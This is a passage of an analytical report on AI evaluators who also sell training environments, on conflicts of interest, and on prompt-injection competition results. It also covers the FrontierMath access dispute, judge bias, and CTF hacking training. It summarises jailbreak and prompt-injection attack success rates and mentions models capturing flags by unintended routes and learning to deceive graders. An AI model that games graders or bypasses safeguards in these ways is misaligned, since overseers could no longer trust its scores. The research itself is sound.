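
Kolter still held the post in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that the researcher Paul Christiano would join the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's governance, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models.

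OpenAI also uses Gray Swan's platform, according to Gray Swan's announcement of $40 million in new investment, which named Anthropic and Meta as users too. If the case for releasing an OpenAI model includes a Gray Swan test, a co-founder of Gray Swan heads the committee that reviews that case. The committee could also bring Gray Swan work by asking for more outside testing.

OpenAI mentioned Kolter's Gray Swan role when it announced his appointment to the board. The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that Christiano, who also advises CAISI, will take no part at CAISI in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. None of these sources describes a similar arrangement for Kolter and Gray Swan, though OpenAI may have an unpublished one.

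Kolter is a senior author of the prompt injection competition paper, which lists Gray Swan as his affiliation but not OpenAI. The results don't suggest favouritism towards OpenAI, since Anthropic's models were harder to break than OpenAI's. Employees of both labs are also authors.

### Alice

Alice spent eight years collecting harmful material from the internet and now uses that archive to test AI models, according to Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*. Before a release, its researchers try malicious prompts and agent tasks to look for unintended behaviour, vulnerability to prompt injection and ways to bypass the safeguards. Alice names Anthropic, Google and Cohere among its customers. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, would not tell Bloomberg which of their models Alice had tested, citing confidentiality.

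The company also works for businesses that use the finished models. They add their own rules to the lab's safeguards and run simulated attacks to find data leaks. In August 2026 Alice raised $140 million, bringing its total funding to $280 million. Schwartz put the company's value at close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers put it at $700 million to $800 million.

Dina describes Alice as selling tests and protection, not training data, so on this evidence Alice is an evaluator. A labeled archive of harmful material would be useful for training filters, and records of successful attacks could train models, but these possible uses don't establish that Alice sells training data. Alice still depends on good relations with the labs it tests, and its confidentiality makes it harder to study than Gray Swan, which publishes papers and many of its scores.

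### How far trained resistance goes

Models have become harder to misuse since Arena opened. Fredrikson told Kahn that the labs had made them substantially more robust. He sells testing to these labs and might want to praise them, but he would also lose business if people thought the problem was solved. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, the hardest model to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, against which 0.3% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI reported a gain after training a model against its internal attacker, which is more direct evidence that training helps.

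Dziemian and colleagues compared two generations of one model on the same 2,679 attacks, of which 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop comes from the choice of attacks, since participants had developed many of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

General ability does not seem to explain which models resist attacks well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, but attacks on them succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Across all the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between science scores and resistance, which could easily have arisen by chance. They conclude that a model's family and the way its developer trained it matter more. This supports the case for safety training, although developers don't reveal enough about their methods to show which part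 of the training helped.

In the same competition, successful attacks on each model kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate as participants made more attempts, with no sign that they were running out of ways to break it. Meta had trained one of the 13 models, SecAlign-70B, specifically to resist prompt injection. It was one of the open-weight models, which were generally easier to break than the Claude and GPT models. Nobody tested the same model without that training, so the result can't show how much the training helped, only that it was not enough to stop people who could keep trying.

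Defences that look perfect on a fixed test can fail in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers who adapted to each defence easily got past some with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

Repeated attempts can succeed even when the success rate is very low. If each of the 200 attempts that Shade gets had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. The real chances vary by scenario. Participants never broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so 200 attempts might all fail in some of those and succeed easily elsewhere.

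Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what an agent can do, and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions, in addition to training the model. An agent without access to a bank account can't send money to an attacker, even if it has never seen that kind of attack.

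## How training sales can affect an evaluator's judgement

Suppose an evaluator charges a lab $300,000 to test a new model and also sells the lab $3 million of training environments. The testers find something the lab will dislike, and the evaluator's managers think publishing it carries a 10% risk of losing the training contract. The expected loss is $300,000, equal to the fee for the test.

If a firm sold only the test and the lab was equally likely to take its testing elsewhere, the firm's expected loss from publishing the same finding would be 10% of $0.3 million, or $30,000. The expected loss for the firm with both contracts is $330,000, eleven times as much. These figures are revenue, but the ratio is the same for profit if both contracts have the same profit margin.

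A training contract can influence an evaluation even if the lab threatens no one and the testers invent nothing, because evaluators make many judgement calls. For example, METR's reviewers roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 by deciding which successes to count. Evaluators also decide how many attempts to give a model and whether a weakness belongs in the summary or an appendix. An evaluator worried about a contract can choose the more lenient option each time and sincerely believe each choice was reasonable.

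### When reputation is worth more

Evaluators can reply that nobody would buy tests from a company known to skew the results. Whether that risk outweighs the income from a training contract depends on how likely they are to be caught and how much business they would then lose.

Suppose the firm has the same two contracts with each of four labs, worth $13.2 million in total. If a softened report were exposed, the firm would lose half of that, or $6.6 million. Softening the report avoids an expected loss of $0.33 million, so it pays only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. On these numbers, an honest report is the better business decision whenever someone is reasonably likely to check it.

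But labs buy environments to improve their models, and they might keep buying from a firm whose reputation for testing was damaged. If exposure lost the firm only its testing work, it would lose $1.2 million, and softening its findings would be profitable unless the chance of exposure was above about 28%. As a firm earns more from training, a smaller share of its income depends on outsiders believing its tests.

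An evaluator's concern for its reputation protects the public best when other people can repeat its tests and when it earns most of its income from testing. Outsiders can largely repeat ExploitBench's tests, since its grader and most of its transcripts are public. A confidential assessment of an unreleased model is hard to repeat because the lab may have changed the model by the time outsiders get it. Founders who hope to sell their company within two years also have less to fear from slow damage to its reputation than those who expect to run it for twenty.

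The evaluator also has two audiences, the lab and the readers of its published report. A lab that pays for training wants to know exactly where its model fails, so the evaluator gains nothing by misleading it in private. But the evaluator can report every failure to the lab's engineers, leave some failures out of the published report, and still keep an excellent reputation with the lab.

### Testing one's own product

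When a firm tests a model trained on material it supplied, a poor score also reflects badly on its product. Rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have faced a similar problem. For a fee, some would tell a company what rating it could expect after a planned merger or share repurchase. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) recounts that Robin Monro-Davies, then head of the agency Fitch, recognised in 2001 that an agency that has promised a top rating finds it harder to change its mind later. An evaluator that has told a lab to expect a ten-point gain from its environments is in much the same position when it tests the new model.

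The problem is smaller if a program does the grading and the tasks are unrelated to the training material, and larger if the firm reuses its rubrics or attackers.

### Choosing tests that advertise the product

A firm can measure honestly and still benefit from its choice of what to measure. When every model does badly on a benchmark, the results are good advertising for environments that teach the missing skill. Bugcrowd sells training in the skills that ExploitBench tests, and Mercor has calculated what a rise on a leaderboard is worth to its customers.

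Selling training products affects which risks evaluators measure, even if all their scores are right. A company that sells hacking environments has a commercial reason to build better hacking tests, but little commercial reason to test whether models deceive their developers. Buyers will see many careful results for skills that companies can sell training in, and may wrongly assume that evaluators looked for other risks and found nothing worth reporting.

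### Silence, and the need for access

An evaluator can also protect a client by saying nothing, and its contract may require that. METR's chief executive said in an interview that METR had tested models under non-disclosure agreements and "didn't have formal authorisation to alert anyone" to concerns. The quotation appears in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The adviser adds that unnamed insiders at evaluation organisations fear losing access to models if they criticise the labs publicly. Readers cannot check that claim, and the adviser has a campaign to promote. One commenter who rejected most of the essay still thought this was a better criticism than its complaints about staff moving between labs and evaluators.

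Control over access to their models gives labs influence even over evaluators that take no money from them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that developers decide who may examine their models and what kind of access they get, and that researchers who probe models risk being shut out or threatened with legal action. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that labs control the terms whether they invite an evaluator or pay one. Several of these writers work for evaluation organisations, so they have experience of the problem but also a stake in how it is solved.

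In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings had begun by November. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such evaluators keep full editorial control and avoid significant commercial ties to the lab, which would surely include a training contract worth ten times the testing fee.

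An evaluator that gave up training sales would still need access to labs' models, so it would not be independent, but a lab would have one less thing to take away from it. If a lab cut off access after a harsh report, the evaluator could still hope to test other labs' models the next year. An evaluator that also lost training contracts might have to lay off the staff it hired to fulfil them.

### Which way the score would move

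The score that flatters a client's AI model may be high or low, and it may differ from the score that best sells the evaluator's training product. People who worry about conflicts of interest usually assume that the evaluator will flatter the model.

A firm that sells capability training benefits when the models it helps train visibly improve. If it trains models to find software flaws, its best advertisement is a chart showing that each new model finds more of them. The lab may want the same chart for customers who will use the model to secure their own code. But when the test is meant to show whether the model is dangerous, the lab may want a low score, since a high one could lead to extra safeguards or a delayed release. The firm's wish to show progress would then conflict with its wish to please the lab, and outsiders could not tell which was stronger.

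An evaluator can also easily produce low scores without cheating, by giving the model fewer attempts or simpler tools. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on ExploitBench with OpenAI's own coding tool than in the standard set-up.

A firm that sells robustness training gains most when a model does badly at first and then improves. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 attacks on a model before training and 1,000 after. Clear successes fall from 50 to 30, and 20 attacks are borderline each time.

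| How the firm counts borderline attacks | Before training | After training | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| as successes both times | 70 | 50 | 29% |
| as failures both times | 50 | 30 | 40% |
| as successes before and failures after | 70 | 30 | 57% |

The firm could defend either way of counting. Each attack success rate would look reasonable by itself, and only the comparison between them would be misleading. Readers therefore need to know what a firm sells to judge whether its scores are likely to be too high or too low.

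### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute about a lab's influence over an evaluator concerns OpenAI's access to an Epoch AI benchmark and the late disclosure of its support. Epoch AI announced the benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024. It consists of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which according to Fortune had scored slightly over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved about 2%. The fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned the company.

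A contractor who had worked on the benchmark raised this in January 2025 in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, and the contractor believed most of them expected only Epoch AI to have the answers.

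Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

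Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the replies to the contractor's post and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He explained that the contract had barred it from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch AI told only some of them.

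A mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath wrote in the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that it had been easy to guess the project had an industry sponsor. The mathematician had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later thought staying had been right. Other contributors might have decided differently if they had known about the sponsor.

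#### The promise not to train

Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Several people urged him to get the agreement in writing. Another contributor doubted that a written agreement would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had complied. OpenAI staff have denied training o1 or o3 on the data or using it to guide their development.

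Epoch AI sold a test and does not appear to have sold training material. But OpenAI owned hundreds of hard problems with worked solutions, much like the material labs buy for training, and only a spoken promise restricted it from training on them.

A lab that promises not to train on an evaluator's problems could also still use them in other ways. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that a lab could use the problems to check whether a new method works. If it then kept the version of a model that scored best on FrontierMath, the result would be inflated even if no version had trained on the problems. Keeping the version that did best against Shade would inflate that result in the same way. A commenter objected that OpenAI could have written its own validation problems or hired mathematicians to do so, so the access would have saved it only a little time. This is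 a good reason to doubt that FrontierMath greatly helped OpenAI's research, but the score would still be inflated if OpenAI chose its models using these particular problems.

#### What the held-out problems show

The held-out problems were meant to settle such doubts, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced o3's result. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote around the same time that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI had not independently verified the 25% score. He personally thought the score was legitimate.

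Epoch AI later got lower results than OpenAI had. Epoch AI explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it took no part in OpenAI's runs, which may have used better tools, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The difference therefore does not show that OpenAI misreported anything.

A better check is to compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, which Epoch AI tested before release. Tier 4 is a later, harder set that OpenAI also commissioned.

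| Problems | Solutions OpenAI has | Score on these | Solutions held out | Score on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

The model did better on the problems with shared solutions in the first row and worse on them in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro's results are similar. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved were held out.

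These results give no sign that OpenAI benefited from its access, but the test is weak. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, an ordinary significance test would detect only a gap of about 15 points or more. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems, though not the solutions. Results for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro cannot show what happened with o3.

#### What Epoch AI changed

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath had reduced confidence in its models' results on that benchmark. He promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them, and name the funders before release. He also mentioned that Besiroglu and three colleagues had left to found Mechanize, which builds training environments. Staff can evidently move from measuring models to supplying their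 training even when their former employer only measures them.

In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them. A newer benchmark uses problems that mathematicians have not solved, so Epoch AI had no answer key to share when it chose them. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a computer can check any proposed solution.

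OpenAI remains a client of Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two OpenAI contracts for 2026, one for an audit of FrontierMath's data and one for the program that checks solutions to the unsolved problems. Epoch AI now discloses such work and says that, before accepting a partner, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence.

### When a data vendor ranks its customers

Training revenue is a more direct concern with Scale AI, which sold training data to labs and also ranked their models on a private leaderboard called SEAL. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses the company as its main example and makes two arguments.

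Scale's website listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while its leaderboard ranked their models. This gives a vendor a financial reason to choose test questions that suit its customers, and outsiders can't notice if the test is private. It could also disadvantage smaller developers that buy nothing from the vendor. The post offers no evidence that Scale did this, but proposes that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests.

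The second argument applies even if everyone is honest. A vendor hires experts to write example answers, and a lab trains its model on them. If the same experts later judge that model, they may prefer its answers because it has learned to write as they do. Keeping the test questions secret would not prevent this, because the experts' taste would still shape both the training answers and the judging.

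To test the second argument, the researchers replaced one vendor's experts with GPT-4o and the other's with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. The two trained models then answered 805 new questions, and for almost every question, GPT-4o and Claude each judged which of the two answers was better.

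| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Changing the judge moved the result by almost 12 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena's rating scale, the model trained on GPT-4o's answers scored 1003 with one judge and 959 with the other. That 44-point difference is larger than the 5- to 20-point leads that companies had boasted about.

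The judges' preferences differed in the expected direction, but the experiment cannot show which judge was fairer because it includes no neutral one. Claude may have favoured its own student model, or GPT-4o may have favoured its own enough to turn a clear loss into a tie. *Preference Leakage* had already found that model judges favour models trained on their output, which makes it more likely that the effect is real for language models.

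It is a plausible guess that writing training data for a model biases human annotators when they judge it. The answers of thousands of experts at a real vendor vary more than those of a single model, and labs mix them with data from many other sources. Either would probably weaken the effect. A vendor could measure it by having two groups of people judge the same models, one that had written training data for them and one that had not.

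### What happened in finance

Baghai and Becker measured how side contracts affect credit ratings. In 2010 India's market regulator required rating agencies to disclose which borrowers also paid them for other services, such as risk-management advice. The researchers used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015, 473 of which had bought such services.

Companies that paid a rating agency for other services had ratings about three notches higher than the rest (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+). But large, profitable companies buy more of these services, so Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies had given the same company in the same year. An agency that sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't. The difference was larger when the company paid more.

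The effect was larger, about one notch, among companies whose ratings differed between agencies and included at least one just below a level that matters to regulators or investors. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this figure because they used the ratings themselves to select the companies.

Baghai and Becker used later defaults to check whether the higher ratings were right, since an agency that advises a company may know it better. Among companies with similar ratings, those that had bought other services defaulted more often, and those that had paid more defaulted even more often. The high ratings were therefore too generous on average. Baghai and Becker stress that they found no evidence of anyone paying for a rating.

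The bias appeared even though the agencies had taken precautions. They sold the other services through separate subsidiaries, had policies meant to keep the analysts free from commercial influence, and disclosed on their websites which companies had bought those services. The median payment was also small, about $7,600 at the exchange rate Baghai and Becker use.

Research is mixed on whether accounting firms do better or worse audits of companies they also advise. The advisory work gives a firm a reason to be lenient, but the firm may also learn things that improve the audit. The United States severely restricted such work after the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, as Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* recounts. Today's auditors are therefore a poor guide to what happens when the side contract is very large.

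### How far the comparison carries

AI evaluators resemble the Indian rating agencies in the ways that most affect the incentive. The organisation under assessment pays for the assessment and buys other services from the same firm, and outsiders rely on the result. A score just below the level at which a lab must add safeguards may be especially valuable to the lab. AI evaluators also have fewer customers than rating agencies, so one client can make up a far larger share of their income.

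The size of the effect in credit ratings can't be applied to AI evaluations, because a third of a notch has no equivalent in attack success rates or hours of work. Borrowers nearly always want higher ratings, while labs may want some scores to be low. Software grades many AI tests, which leaves less room for leniency than there is in judging a company's finances, though people still choose the tasks and the set-up.

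Baghai and Becker could find the bias because several agencies rated the same company on the same scale, the agencies had to disclose their side contracts, and later defaults showed which of them had been too generous. Outsiders have almost none of this information about AI evaluators. Labs rarely hire several firms to run the same test, and the contracts are secret. If a model proves more dangerous than its evaluator reported, nobody may connect the danger to the report.

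Nobody has publicly shown that an AI evaluator altered a result to protect its training revenue, and there is some evidence of the opposite. Gray Swan published poor results for models from Google DeepMind, which had sponsored an earlier competition, and from Amazon, which had helped to design the test. But sponsoring a competition is different from buying millions of dollars of training data. A bias as small as the one in India would also be impossible to detect from a single report.

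### The case for combining the roles

Some of the people who are best at testing models may also be the best at building training material. A supplier sees models attempt tasks many thousands of times and learns how they deceive graders, which can help it write tests that are harder to cheat. Bugcrowd had to solve the problem of the easiest flaw before it could sell its environments, and a benchmark with the same fault would mismeasure what models can do. Banning such firms from testing would exclude some people who understand the newest models well.

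Evaluators that sell training products may also get better access. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers withhold details from evaluators and give them very little time. A supplier already works with the lab's engineers, and a lab that depends on its products may listen when the supplier asks for another week. But the same relationship makes suppliers reluctant to offend the lab, and no study has tested whether they get more time or information.

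The most practical argument for selling training products is that the profits could pay for public tests that no customer would order. Careful testing is expensive, and requests for training far outnumber requests for benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that evaluators sometimes depend on the labs for funding as well as access. Epoch AI defends its consulting in a similar way, saying that it reinvests any profit and uses most of it to subsidise public research.

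Evaluators can also raise money from grants and donations, which provide most of Epoch AI's funding. Coefficient Giving alone gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. Few evaluators have a donor of that size. In the essay, however, ControlAI's adviser complains that evaluators spend public and philanthropic funds on testing that the labs then get for free.

The arguments from skill and money are stronger than the argument from access because they don't depend on the evaluator selling training to the lab whose model it tests. A firm could use what it learned from one customer to test another lab's model, or spend its training profits on tests that someone else runs. But there are only about five leading labs, all possible customers, so a supplier that refused to sell training to the labs it tests would lose a good deal of business.

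## Whether evaluators' training products speed up the capabilities they measure

An evaluator's training products speed up the development of a dangerous skill only if training on such products improves the skill, labs use the evaluator's products for that purpose, and labs have no equally fast way to get the same improvement. Experiments on small models clearly show that such training works. Much less is public about how labs use the products they buy, or how long the same improvement would have taken without them.

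### Experiments on small models

Several experiments use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which come from hacking contests. The player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 658 challenges from a public archive and had a language model build a container for each one. Two large open models then attempted the challenges, sometimes with hints from contestants' published solutions, and solved 274. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 to imitate 486 of the successful attempts.

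*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attempts at challenges instead of using the challenges themselves. One language model played the contestant while another, which had read a published solution, imitated the computer's replies. This produced 9,464 attempts. Both projects tested their models on the same 323 tasks from three other CTF collections, after removing training material that overlapped with them.

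| Model | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 real attempts) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 simulated attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

After the CTF-Dojo training, the largest model solved about 103 of the 323 tasks, up from 71. Half of that gain came from tasks written for high-school students. The model solved seven of the 40 tasks from professional contests, up from two.

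*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out a weakness in CTF-Dojo's training data. An attempt counts as a success if it produces the flag, and nobody checks how the model got it, so some of the 486 examples may demonstrate shortcuts. The better results on separate tasks suggest that most of the examples taught something useful.

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), Normann, Happe and colleagues tested more carefully how far such training carries over. They trained a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user's account. A program generated the practice computers, each with one of ten kinds of weakness, and avoided the passwords, file paths and other details used in the final test. Each model attempted each of the test's 12 scenarios ten times.

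The untrained model succeeded in 40.8% of runs within 20 rounds of commands. Training it to imitate 2,000 attempts by a stronger model raised that to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run. All of the trained model's failures came in one scenario, which involved a kind of weakness the researchers had deliberately left out of training. A 93.3% success rate over 120 runs means eight failures, so the model succeeded in only two of its ten runs of that scenario. It had learned to handle familiar kinds of weakness on new computers, but it usually failed on the unfamiliar kind.

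*unix-ctf* (2026) also found uneven gains. Training on automatically generated Unix puzzles could improve a model's results on hand-made CTF tasks, but the trained models failed some tasks they had solved before training.

### Hacking skill in larger models

All these models started far behind the frontier, and a few hundred examples might add much less to a frontier model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of a model with about a trillion parameters. Security tasks made up 4% of its reinforcement learning, and coding tasks made up 68%. In each security task, the model had to trigger a particular flaw in real software. The larger of the two new models, Pro, scored 94.0% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of the same kind of work, compared with 40.0% for its predecessor. On ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires a working attack, the score rose from 0.2% to 17.8%.

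The comparison can't isolate the effect of the security tasks, because Xiaomi changed much else between the two generations, and the score on a coding benchmark also rose, from 19.0% to 71.9%. CyberGym takes its software flaws from the same public collection as Xiaomi's training tasks, which may have inflated the newer model's CyberGym score.

The smaller new model, Flash, went through similar reinforcement learning. It scored 95.1% on CyberGym, slightly better than Pro, but only 6.0% on ExploitGym. Apparently, practice was enough to make both models good at triggering flaws, but turning a flaw into an attack depended more on a model's general ability.

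Anthropic explains the hacking skill of Mythos Preview in a similar way. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

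Because of the word "explicitly", the statement could be true even if Anthropic's coding tasks included security tasks, as long as hacking wasn't a goal of the training. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what Anthropic trained the model on. The statement covers only Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5, which followed in June. Bugcrowd launched its training product a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but Mayhem had been supplying training environments before then, so the dates don't show whether Anthropic bought any.

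Some evidence counts against the idea that coding practice is enough. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models specially trained to repair software. None solved more than 2.0% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%. In the Cyber-Zero experiments, a software-repair model with 32 billion parameters scored 12.7% on the CTF tasks, then 26.3% after security training. But these models were fairly small and narrowly trained, whereas Anthropic credits broad improvement in a very large one.

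If Anthropic is right, ordinary coding environments probably improved its model's hacking skill more than security environments did. Many companies sell ordinary coding environments, and most of these companies are not evaluators.

### What labs do with the products

Bugcrowd's own account of its customers and deliveries is the most direct evidence that an evaluator's training products reach labs. But a lab that receives an environment may use it only as a test, or not at all.

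Suppliers often can't tell whether their products speed up capabilities. The founder of one start-up told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used its environments for reinforcement learning and how much to produce example solutions. Labs also change their methods, so a supplier's knowledge goes out of date. Brumley's modest guess that Bugcrowd had some effect on models' security skills is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

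A lab could answer this question by publishing where its training tasks came from. Xiaomi did so in part, reporting that it licensed some coding tasks from data vendors but built its security tasks from public records of software flaws. A lab that wanted to train its models to carry out harder attacks might have more reason to buy security tasks.

### What labs could get elsewhere

Xiaomi's public records came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs until they crash. Xiaomi says OSS-Fuzz offers tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, far more than any other source of security tasks. The company spent $2.6 million on computing for Pro's reinforcement learning. If security tasks cost as much to run as the other tasks, their 4% share came to about $104,000, not counting the cost of the staff who prepared them.

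Training environments are also getting easier to build automatically. An expert might need up to an hour to set up one CTF-Dojo challenge by hand, while Zhuo and colleagues' software took half a second on average. About 98% of the resulting containers passed their checks. Even by hand, one person could have set up 658 challenges in about 16 working weeks, at an hour each. *SETA* (2026) converts public questions and answers, along with other sources, into environments for training models to use a command line. Normann and colleagues have published their code and data, and commercial suppliers such as Turing sell security tasks too.

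These figures and the Bugcrowd customer's estimate of years of work for a few hundred environments may both be right, because CTF challenges are small and designed for people to solve, while building environments from real flaws means getting old versions of large programs running again. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 403 candidate flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and kept only 185 after checking them. They also had to repair many old builds of other programs.

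A lack of skilled staff may be more limiting than a lack of raw material. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing enough good tasks. Labs are also hiring for this work themselves, and Barber and Denain cite job advertisements from xAI and Anthropic. An evaluator that already knows how to check whether an attack worked still has an advantage, probably largest for difficult attacks on well-defended software.

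### A rough estimate of the time saved

The time a lab saves by buying from an evaluator can be estimated as

months saved = months to build the material in-house × share the lab would not have obtained elsewhere

The numbers below are invented to show how the result changes.

| Invented case | Months to build in-house | Share not available elsewhere | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering flaws from public records | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
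| A mixed catalogue of security tasks | 6 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Attacks on well-defended browsers | 12 | 60% | 7.2 |

The formula gives the delay in getting the training material, which may be longer than the delay in gaining the skill. A lab can start training before it has all the material, and if general progress in coding brings hacking skill anyway, missing the material may delay it very little. But a supplier may sell the same environments to several labs. Those without a good security team would then save the most time, so the sales could spread a skill to more developers even if they barely affected the leading one.

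Trends in benchmark scores can't show whether evaluators' training products speed up the capabilities they measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute also called Mythos Preview a step up, when models' cyber skills were already improving rapidly. The confidence interval is too wide to detect a saving of 1.5 months. The trend also includes anything that suppliers contributed to earlier models, so a model that is on trend may still owe some of its skill to them.

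### Benchmarks that nobody has to buy

Evaluators can influence training without selling anything. A published benchmark gives a lab's engineers a definite target and an automatic way to measure progress, and a low score in a system card gives them a reason to improve it. The CyberGym benchmark has appeared in system cards for Claude and two Chinese models, Kimi and GLM. The best CyberGym score that Wang, Shi and colleagues reported was 22.0%, from GPT-5. By June 2026, Epoch AI suspected that leading models had reached about the highest score possible. This rise doesn't prove that labs trained on CyberGym, since the models were improving at most things.

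CyberGym and ExploitGym both come as packaged tasks with a container and a grader, so either could also serve as a training set.

| | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,507 | 898 |
| Software | 188 open-source projects | open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel |
| What the model must do | trigger a flaw from a description | use a flaw to run code without permission |
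| Reference solutions | one for every task | not for every task |
| Best result when published | 22.0% (GPT-5) | 157 tasks, or 17.5% (Mythos Preview) |

*Mastermind* (2026) has already trained a model on CyberGym, using a variant of GRPO that rewards progress through the benchmark's tasks. The reference solutions are also useful for training, because a developer can use them to confirm that every task is possible. However, Xiaomi considered CyberGym's grader too unreliable for its own training. That grader compares the faulty and repaired programs, so it rejects a correct answer if the repair was incomplete. Xiaomi's grader instead compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original report.

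ExploitGym would make a harder training set. All the models together, including some with extra time, solved only 239 of its 898 tasks. A weaker model would fail most of them on every attempt and so learn little. The set could work well for a strong model, even with a cruder grader than the benchmark's. GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks, but ExploitGym counts only the 120 in which it used the intended flaw. A lab that rewarded every captured flag would also reinforce the other 90 attacks, which are still practice at hacking.

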